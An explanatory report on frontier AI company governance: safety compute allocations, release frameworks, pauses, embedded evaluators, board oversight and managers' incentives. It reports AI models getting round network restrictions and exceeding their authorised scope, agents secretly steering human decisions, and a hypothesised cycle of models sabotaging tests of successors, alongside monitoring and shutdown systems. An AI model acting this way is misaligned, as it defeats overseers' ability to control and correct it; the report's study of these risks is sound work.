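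Hood gave no dollar amount, but later figures allow a rough estimate. Azure's revenue was $33.17 billion between July and September 2026, up 48% from a year earlier, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. It was therefore about $22.4 billion in the same months of 2025 and probably a little more in the quarter Hood was discussing. At 39% growth, revenue a year before that quarter would have been at least $16 billion, so each percentage point of growth was worth roughly $160 million. Growth of just over 40% would have brought in slightly more than $160 million in extra revenue, but the true amount could be much larger, since "over 40" has no upper limit.

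The day after the results, Microsoft's shares fell as much as 12% before closing 10% lower at $433.50, GeekWire reported. The company lost $357 billion of market value, the second-largest single-day loss in stock market history, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a loss of more than $440 billion as of noon, before the shares partly recovered.

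Hood's division of the chips does not by itself explain the $357 billion that Microsoft's shareholders lost. The shares were already falling in evening trading before she made her remark about the chips, as the analyst who prompted it pointed out. Azure's growth had missed forecasts by only 0.4 percentage points, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020* (2026). Investors also disliked a 66% rise in capital spending, a weak forecast for the division that includes Windows, and the news that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion of contracted future revenue. Public information does not show how much each factor contributed to the fall.

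Azure's growth reached 43% in the quarter to June 2026 and 48% in the next. Microsoft attributed much of the June quarter's improvement to using its chips more efficiently and getting new ones running sooner. It was still increasing its spending on research compute, so it apparently did not have to cut research to please investors.

The episode shows that investors can see some uses of compute more easily than others. Microsoft reports Azure's growth every quarter, while the value of research may take years to appear. A chief executive who worries about the share price therefore has a reason to favour customers over researchers when dividing compute. Safety research is at an even greater disadvantage, because its best result may be preventing an accident, which investors would not see.

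### Making a safety allocation checkable

A company that wants outsiders to believe in a guaranteed minimum has to settle a few details before compute runs short. Tern could promise its safety researchers 10% of its compute in these terms:

| Detail | Wording that invites a dispute | Wording an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | "10% of our compute" | 10% of all the computing capacity Tern owns or rents in that quarter, including capacity for customers |
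| Period | "Over the next four years" | Every quarter; Tern makes up any shortfall in the following quarter |
| What counts | "Safety work" | Projects on a list that the board's safety committee approves in advance |
| Shortages | Nothing | Safety research keeps its 10% of whatever capacity remains |
| Reassignment | "Leadership may adjust" | Only the safety committee may reassign it; the chief executive may borrow it for up to 72 hours |
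| Audit | Nothing | An outside auditor checks usage logs and publishes the percentage |

A company that reserves a percentage of its computing power for a purpose has to recalculate the amount as its total grows. Anthropic's compute spending is increasing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At Anthropic's rate, 10% of this year's spending would be 2.5% of next year's.

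The denominator also has to account for chip quality. Suppose Tern has 50,000 old chips and 50,000 new ones, each three times as powerful. It could give safety researchers 10,000 old chips and claim to have delivered 10%. But its total capacity equals 200,000 old chips, so the researchers would have only 5%. Converting all chips into one unit, as Epoch does with the H100, prevents this.

The accounting period should be short enough for someone to notice a failure while the team still exists. Quarterly accounting fits how OpenAI budgeted in 2023. Tern may also need to specify hours of the day, because a team that gets all its compute at three in the morning can run long experiments but can't easily test models interactively.

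The safety team may use less than its promised share even if managers keep their promise. Say Tern has 216 million chip-hours in a quarter, which is 100,000 identical chips running for 90 days. The safety team should get 21.6 million. The logs show that it used 14 million, asked for another 6 million and was refused, and never requested the remaining 1.6 million. Tern broke its promise on the 6 million. The team may not have requested the last 1.6 million because it has too few researchers. Other teams could use those chips instead of leaving them idle, as long as the safety team could get them back within a day of needing them.

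Defining what counts as safety research is harder. A company could label nearly all the testing of a new product that way and reach 10% without funding anything new. Tern's committee could exclude tests that the company must run before a release, and publish short descriptions of the projects it accepts. Some cases would still be arguable, such as work on making a model follow instructions, which can improve both its safety and its sales.

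The executives who refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute also had to supply the rest of OpenAI. To avoid this conflict, a company should let someone who isn't responsible for those other needs decide whether to reassign a safety team's compute. At OpenAI, this could be the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic, it could be a board committee of directors elected by the trust. Either committee would need its own staff to judge whether an emergency was real. The chief executive should still be able to borrow the safety team's chips for a few days during a cyberattack or a major outage, provided that they tell the committee immediately and give the team back the computing time it lost.

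The auditor needs logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips, invoices from cloud companies to confirm the total, and a record of refused requests. Tern could publish only the percentage and show the auditor the total in confidence, since companies may object that publishing their total compute would help competitors. The auditor can check whether the researchers got their chip-hours, but other researchers would have to judge whether they did anything useful with them.

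## Deciding whether to train and release a model

When a research team has the chips it needs, someone still has to decide whether to go ahead with the training run and, later, whether to release the model. Frontier AI companies describe how they make these decisions in their safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can change.

### A decision at Tern, step by step

Suppose Tern has trained a model that may be good at breaking into computer systems. Its staff test the model on hacking tasks, and an outside laboratory repeats some of the tests. The staff then judge from the results whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which Tern's framework requires stronger safeguards. If it has, testers try to get round those safeguards. A group that did not build the model recommends a release, a delay or a release with limits, and a named executive decides.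 Anyone who disagrees needs a way to appeal to a body that can reverse the decision before the release date. Tern records the evidence, the objections and the reasons for the decision so that somebody can check them later.

Tests rarely settle whether a model has reached the threshold. Suppose the staff put the chance at 30%, and stronger safeguards would take a month and cost Tern $300 million in sales. If the model has crossed the threshold and Tern releases it without them, the expected harm is $5 billion. Releasing now therefore has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, five times the cost of waiting, and waiting would be worthwhile at any probability above 6%. But if Tern's framework required safeguards only once staff thought the model had probably crossed the threshold, Tern would release it without them. A framework should therefore state what the staff must be sure of and how sure they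 must be.

OpenAI took a cautious approach to Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It immediately tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. It did not formally place Astra at that level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

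Anthropic has moved in the other direction on one important threshold. From October 2024 its staff had to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. Under the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. That means either that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, to two years of normal progress in one, probably because of automation. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

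Anthropic may soon have to apply this definition. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found that internal AI systems were probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This measure is narrower than the policy's, but Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet the policy's definition.

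### Who holds each step

The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the rules OpenAI has added since.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Staff and outside experts test the model | Staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues criticise |
| Threshold | "High" blocks a release until safeguards are adequate; "Critical" also demands safeguards during development | A list of dangerous abilities and uses, each with planned safeguards |
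| Recommendation | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | The experts' Risk Report, with the criticism attached |
| Approval | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy; sometimes the board and the trust as well |
| Appeal | The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release | The trust can ask for an outside review; staff can report breaches of the policy |
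| Record | Public safety reports; a safety case for work that uses AI agents | A Risk Report every three to six months, with unredacted copies for at least 200 employees |

Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to train and release a model. OpenAI's leaders may reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

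Anthropic's board and trust normally receive the Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it. They can object, but it may be too late. They have to explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the additional risk small. Executives who wanted to avoid that vote would have a reason to argue that the model was safe in itself. A simpler rule would be to send the trust every report on a much more capable model a week before the decision.

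The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The officer could catch a contract that promises a customer a model by a certain date, before the deadline puts pressure on the people who test the model.

Both companies cover training. Anthropic's officer approves relevant development decisions, while OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила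 систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any OpenAI research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

Internal deployment gets less outside attention than public release. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model only if it decides that the model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, and it then has 30 days to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Once a model is in internal use, OpenAI employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and the company's infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An internal model may therefore have more opportunity to do damage than one used by customers.

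In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance, which uses legal compute thresholds to determine which models it covers. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. A director who hears that a model "complies with the framework" therefore needs to know which framework is meant.

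The 2025 frameworks of three competitors were less specific about who decides, and the companies may have changed them since. Google DeepMind required a corporate governance body to accept a safety case before it released a model that had reached a critical capability level. It was extending such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Meta's framework would stop development of a model at the highest risk level and withhold release at the next level down. xAI made deployment depend on test scores, such as a dishonesty rate below 50% on one benchmark. A numerical limit is easy to check, but this one would allow xAI to deploy a model that lied in 49% of the test cases. xAI also planned to make a staff member responsible for each main risk.

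### How the frameworks scored in 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements. The team works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. An imaginary company that matched the highest score among the 12 on each criterion would get 54% overall, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

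| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

Companies could score highest, and improve most, on governance by copying rules their competitors had already written, without waiting for new science. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25%. The median was zero, so the other eight scored zero or close to it. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

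The study acknowledges that it scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. It also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and the scoring involved judgment. The benchmark came from an earlier paper led by one of the same researchers, so a company with a different but sensible system could score badly. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study, so its 34% score is for a version that no longer applies.

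A company's conduct can be stricter or looser than its published documents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI imposed monitoring rules that went beyond its published framework, and it could not have received credit for them in the study. But a company can also drop such rules without telling anyone, because they are not in its framework.

### What companies held back in 2026

Anthropic delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month to better protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. The article does not say who made the decision, though under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were presumably responsible. Anthropic did not say how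 much the delay cost, but it warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The delay is only modest evidence that the company would make sacrifices for the public, because Anthropic was also protecting its most valuable product.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar amount and does not identify who made these decisions. It also reports that ongoing monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

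OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI had another emergency a month later, on 20 September, when a model in training got round network restrictions and gained limited internet access. Pistillo and colleagues write that a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Either the teams missed the 30-minute deadline for highest-priority alerts, or this alert did not have that priority. IT之家 reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

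OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research task within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers. In September, the decision to intervene was the slow part. The Insider reports that a monitoring model can now trigger a stop itself, which could save more time than a faster shutdown.

By a rough calculation, the 11-day pause cost OpenAI at most about $800 million in idle chips. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. If that spending tripled in 2026, as its total compute spending has been doing each year, it would come to about $74 million a day. The actual waste was probably much smaller, since the halt covered only the most capable models and OpenAI could use some of the chips for other work. The estimate excludes sales lost because later models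 arrived late.

A company can release a model while restricting some of its abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 28 days after the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and called Astra the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed. Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, so the limits probably cost it business, though nobody has published an amount.

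Limiting who can use these abilities mainly prevents misuse by customers. It does less to stop a model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted its additional safety work to prevent both dangers. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The cost of that decision is also unknown.

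These cases show that frontier companies sometimes stop for safety, but they are weaker evidence that the frameworks work as designed. The August restrictions on Astra followed from a capability threshold, but the longer pauses at OpenAI came after its models had got past their restrictions.

### Can one company slow down alone?

In the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

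Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the hardest case, in which a careless competitor has a similar model or soon will. Anthropic does not commit to a pause in other cases, but says it would "strongly consider" one.

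Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took a similar position. He proposed evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus takes the same position and describes a business plan that depends on AI systems improving their successors. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without this. A company that gives investors that plan will find it hard to stop at the point where, under its own policy, the risks increase.

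A two-company example shows what the argument depends on. Tern and an invented competitor, Gannet, each decide whether to pause for six months. If both continue, each earns $10 billion. If both pause, each earns $9 billion, since customers have nowhere else to go. If only one pauses, it earns $4 billion and the other earns $16 billion. Each company that continues adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each company $40 billion and everyone else $400 billion. Each decision to continue therefore has an expected cost of $2 billion to each company and $20 billion to everyone else.

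The table shows the results after those expected losses, in billions of dollars.

| | Gannet pauses | Gannet continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Tern pauses** | Tern 9, Gannet 9, outsiders 0 | Tern 2, Gannet 14, outsiders −20 |
| **Tern continues** | Tern 14, Gannet 2, outsiders −20 | Tern 6, Gannet 6, outsiders −40 |

Tern earns more by continuing, whether or not Gannet pauses, and the same is true for Gannet. So both continue and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $9 billion if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

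Yet outsiders still gain if Tern pauses alone, because their expected loss falls from $40 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic's argument holds only if Tern's pause makes Gannet more dangerous. The chance of an accident is 10% if both companies continue, so Tern's pause would increase it only if Gannet's own risk rose from 5% to more than 10%. If Tern were more careful and added only 2 points of risk, Gannet's risk would have to rise above 7%. The argument is therefore stronger for companies that really are safer than their competitors, but every company is likely to think it is safer. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of how much more dangerous its competitors would become.

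The companies could do better if they faced the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each pauses as long as the other does, and stops cooperating for good after a betrayal. Let δ be how much a company values the next round relative to the present one. A company that cheats gets 14 now and 6 in every later round, instead of 9 each time, so cooperation pays if:

9 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 6δ, so δ ≥ 5/8, or about 0.63

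If the other company takes two rounds to notice the cheating, the condition becomes 9 ≥ 14(1 − δ²) + 6δ², so δ must be at least 0.79. Quick detection therefore makes an agreement easier to keep. Companies will find it harder to keep if they believe one round could decide the whole race, because later rounds then matter little to them. AI companies do seem to believe this. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself".

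Most of the numbers in this example are guesses, and it leaves out a lot. There are more than two frontier companies, and the least careful one can spoil an agreement among the rest. The companies disagree about the risk and do not all know what the others are doing. The example also ignores any work Tern does to make its model safer during the pause, which is the usual reason for pausing. Customers may also leave more slowly than the example assumes. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after it announced its August pause, so a company can delay a release by a few weeks without necessarily losing its place among the leaders. The case against one company pausing by itself is much stronger for a year than for a month.

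OpenAI now wants common limits too. On 30 November it proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies do not suffer commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor their systems well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Perplexity depends on the text used, so the companies would have to agree on a text and keep it out of their training data.

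### Evaluators inside the company

An agreement to slow down needs someone to check whether the companies are keeping it. Amodei promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains.

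The evaluators will get only the model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers that each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that this access falls short of Altman's promise. Going by the wording of the promise, he is right, because an employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to include in the terms of an evaluation.

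Under Apollo's terms, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but they let OpenAI keep the most convincing evidence out of the reports.

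METR's assessment of Anthropic's research had similar limits. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the published version omits most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check of how much compute Anthropic gives to safety was dropped partway through the project.

Evaluators working on these terms can inform a go/no-go decision but cannot make one. They also report too slowly to monitor a pause in training. If a company secretly restarted training in the first week and evaluators reported it four months later, the company would already have a long head start. To support an agreement between companies, evaluators would need continuous access to records of large training runs and permission to alert the other parties within days, but they wouldn't need to reveal how the models work.

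### Handing decisions to AI agents

So far, people have made the decisions described in this section. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research worry that this will change. They divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do, and examine how much of each the companies have given to AI agents.

Agents already do much of the work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Agents also do most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people examine about 50 of those. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people examine at most one in a million of all records.

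Companies have delegated decisions to AI less than any other part of AI development. People still set the broad direction of research and approve large training runs and releases. The paper's summary states that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions, and cites as evidence Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. But the figure does not support this claim, because Anthropic defines an agent that leads as one that completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise it and approve the result.

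There is better evidence that the human role is shrinking. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the general direction. Companies also have a strong incentive to go further. Anthropic found that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input. Without that wait, the same work would take a fifth of the time. A company that required human approval might therefore fall behind one that did not, and neither could easily change its rule alone.

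The main concern in the paper is a "misalignment cycle". A model with goals its developers did not intend could help train and test its successor, and either pass on those goals or sabotage the tests that would reveal them. The next model would be more capable and could do the same thing better. A company might not notice, because standard tests have already failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. But no one has observed a complete cycle, and the paper does not estimate how likely one is.

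Requiring human approval may not be much of a safeguard if an AI agent has prepared the options. In 86% of cases in one trial, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. The paper doesn't give the share who would have chosen that option anyway, which weakens the evidence. Still, the result fits the distinction the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole draw between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A board that approves whatever an agent recommends has only formal authority.

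Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions that only people may make, and to disclose any case in which an agent made one anyway. They also propose testing the people who approve such decisions. Tern could plant 20 flawed proposals among those its agents submit for large experiments. If managers rejected only six, the other 14 would have gone ahead with a human signature. Managers would probably miss a larger share of flawed proposals in their ordinary work, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

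It would be sensible to treat an AI system's decision to stop something differently from its decision to start it. OpenAI's monitoring model can now stop a training run, and if such a model does so wrongly, the company loses time and compute. If an agent wrongly approves a run, releases a model or loosens the monitoring of other agents, the company may be unable to undo the damage. People should review the stops as well, because a misaligned monitor could keep interrupting safety experiments. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones.

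## Keeping the board informed and managers accountable

A board can have formal authority over a release but little real authority, because managers decide what the directors learn and when. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in 2024 that the directors had found out about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. The board had the power to delay the launch, but people were already using ChatGPT by the time the directors heard about it.

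Managers can keep important information from a board without lying. Say Tern's staff run 40 safety tests on a new model and four give alarming results. The board papers have room for ten results, and the managers pick ten that raised no concerns. Everything in the papers is accurate, but the directors approve the release without knowing about the four alarming results.

Even honest managers can be late to inform the board. OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand the unauthorised traffic they saw in May 2026, so they could have told directors very little at a June board meeting. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording the time between the first sign of a problem and an adequate assessment of it. Directors could ask for that figure after every incident and, if it grows, find out why.

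### What directors should ask for

| Decision | Before approval | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compute contract | What the company owes if sales stop; how it can leave; any promise to deliver a model by a certain date; at least one alternative | Each quarter: capacity used, new commitments, and how many months the cash would last |
| Training run | What the model might be able to do; which safeguards are ready; who can stop the run, and how long that took in the last rehearsal | Unexpected abilities, security alerts and the response time for each |
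| Release | All test results, including unfinished tests; objections in the objectors' own words; bonuses that depend on the date; a plan for withdrawing the model | Misuse, accidents, near misses and every exception to the safety rules |

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before boards approve a launch, they ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The model would show which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and how the delay would affect cash and pay. Directors who first see those numbers after the safety staff have asked for a delay will review them under pressure.

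Directors should hear about serious incidents before the next board meeting. Tern could require staff to tell the chair of its safety committee within 24 hours whenever a model gets into a network it has no permission to use. Staff can apply that rule without knowing how serious the incident is. Under a similar rule, OpenAI staff might have alerted a director in May. The rule would also produce false alarms, but a director could manage a few unnecessary emails.

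Sharma also wants clear consequences for managers who bypass the rules. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record their name and reasons before the release, so that a chief executive couldn't release the model first and explain the decision later.

### The duty to monitor

Delaware law gives directors a reason to ask for information. Their duty of loyalty includes a duty to monitor the company, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must show that the directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored it. A bad business decision is not enough. Directors who lose such a case may owe damages, because the exemption usually included in the company's charter does not apply.

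*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. A shareholder used the company's records to show that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report problems to it. Managers had received alarming reports about contamination, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

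In 2021 a Delaware court reached a similar decision about Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss it regularly. Managers' occasional reports dealt mainly with production and the effect on the business. According to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. They later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In both cases the courts ruled at an early stage, when they had to assume the allegations were true, so neither decision established that the directors had acted in bad faith.

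A frontier AI company's main risk is its own product, so a board that never discussed model safety would look a lot like Blue Bell's. But the legal minimum for oversight is low. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a case against directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had used its product to break into customers' networks, and the responsible committee had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight, but not bad faith.

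He also noted that the directors had not allowed the company to break a specific law. Blue Bell and Boeing had to follow detailed safety rules, while AI companies have few. A Caremark case against an AI company's directors would therefore be stronger where the law requires the company to follow its own safety framework. Even then, damages would go to the company, not to the people its model had harmed.

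Managers can be liable too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers have a duty to monitor their own areas and report serious warning signs upward. A head of testing who deliberately hid alarming results from the board could breach that duty.

### Safety committees

A board that meets a few times a year can assign a committee to follow safety more closely. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard. Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed in April 2026, is a doctor and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Financial Express notes that he has overseen the development and approval of medicines, which is relevant experience for deciding whether test results justify a release. Liddell was the finance chief of Microsoft and later a Trump White House official. Neither has a background in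 AI safety research.

The details for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are from 2025 or earlier, and they may have changed since.

| Company | Committee | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety and risk | "Helps oversee" model safety and security | Two members; managers normally decide on releases |
| Alphabet | Risk and compliance | Compliance with laws and regulations | It came out of a lawsuit about competition law |
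| Meta | Privacy; audit and risk oversight | Users' data; major risks in general | Neither is mainly about AI models |
| Microsoft | Environmental, social and public policy | Responsible AI, among other subjects | A very broad remit |
| SpaceX | Audit, which every listed company needs | Accounts and financial controls | Unclear who on the board oversees the Grok models |

Two of these committees came from legal settlements. Alphabet agreed in 2025 to create a risk and compliance committee and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years to settle a shareholder lawsuit. Meta's privacy committee comes from a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. That settlement requires the committee's members to be independent and makes them hard to remove. A regulator could require an AI safety committee on the same terms at a company with a controlling founder.

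OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release by itself. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to leave such decisions to Anthropic's board. The full board can still stop a release under its general power to manage the company, but it has to know that there is something to stop. A third committee member who has done safety research would help, as would a budget for outside advisers. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, can also hold meetings without managers, which matters because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board.

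Outside shareholders can do little if the trust fails to act. Sharma reports that they can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a specified group of voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Google's and Amazon's shares presumably would not count because they are non-voting.

### An auditor the chief executive cannot dismiss

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company follows its own rules. A board committee should hire them, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them, because an auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive has a reason to overlook problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing any supervisor's independence by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension.

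An independent auditor could have helped Tern's directors. Suppose she chooses ten of the 40 test results at random. Her chance of picking at least one of the four alarming ones is:

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%

The fraction is the chance that all four are among the 30 results she doesn't check. If she checks 20 results, her chance of finding at least one rises to 95%. She must take the list of tests from the software that ran them, since managers could leave some out of a list they gave her.

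Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not require companies to have internal auditors, although the New York Stock Exchange does. AI companies also have trouble finding people for the job, because those who can judge whether a safety test was done properly have often worked for the team that ran it. A company could pair an experienced auditor with outside specialists, or make researchers wait a year before they audit their former colleagues.

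### What managers gain from a release

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each. If the total includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is roughly $13 million to $17 million. Many employees probably have far less, because senior people and early hires tend to hold the most.

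Shares give employees reasons both to release a model and to hold it back. Suppose a research leader at Tern has $15 million of shares and would get a $500,000 bonus for launching on time. A three-month delay for more tests would reduce the share price by 3%. Skipping the tests would add a 5% chance of an accident that halves the share price.

| | Cost to her of waiting | Expected cost to her of releasing |
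|---|---|---|
| With the launch bonus | $450,000 + $500,000 = $950,000 | $375,000 |
| Without any bonus | $450,000 | $375,000 |
| With a bonus she loses if there is an accident | $450,000 | $375,000 + $25,000 = $400,000 |
| With a bonus she loses if the auditor finds that she skipped required tests | $450,000 | $375,000 + $250,000 = $625,000 |

It is in her interest to wait only in the last row, which assumes that the auditor catches half of such cases. Taking away her bonus after an accident has little effect because accidents are rare, so Tern should penalise skipped tests. It could also make her keep her shares for two years after a release. If she could sell half of them before an accident happened, the $375,000 would fall to $187,500. None of these figures includes harm to the public.

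Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Selling shares makes employees less dependent on the share price, and the cash makes it easier for them to resign over a dangerous decision. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told NPR that so much wealth might instead raise "the temperature and egos" inside the company.

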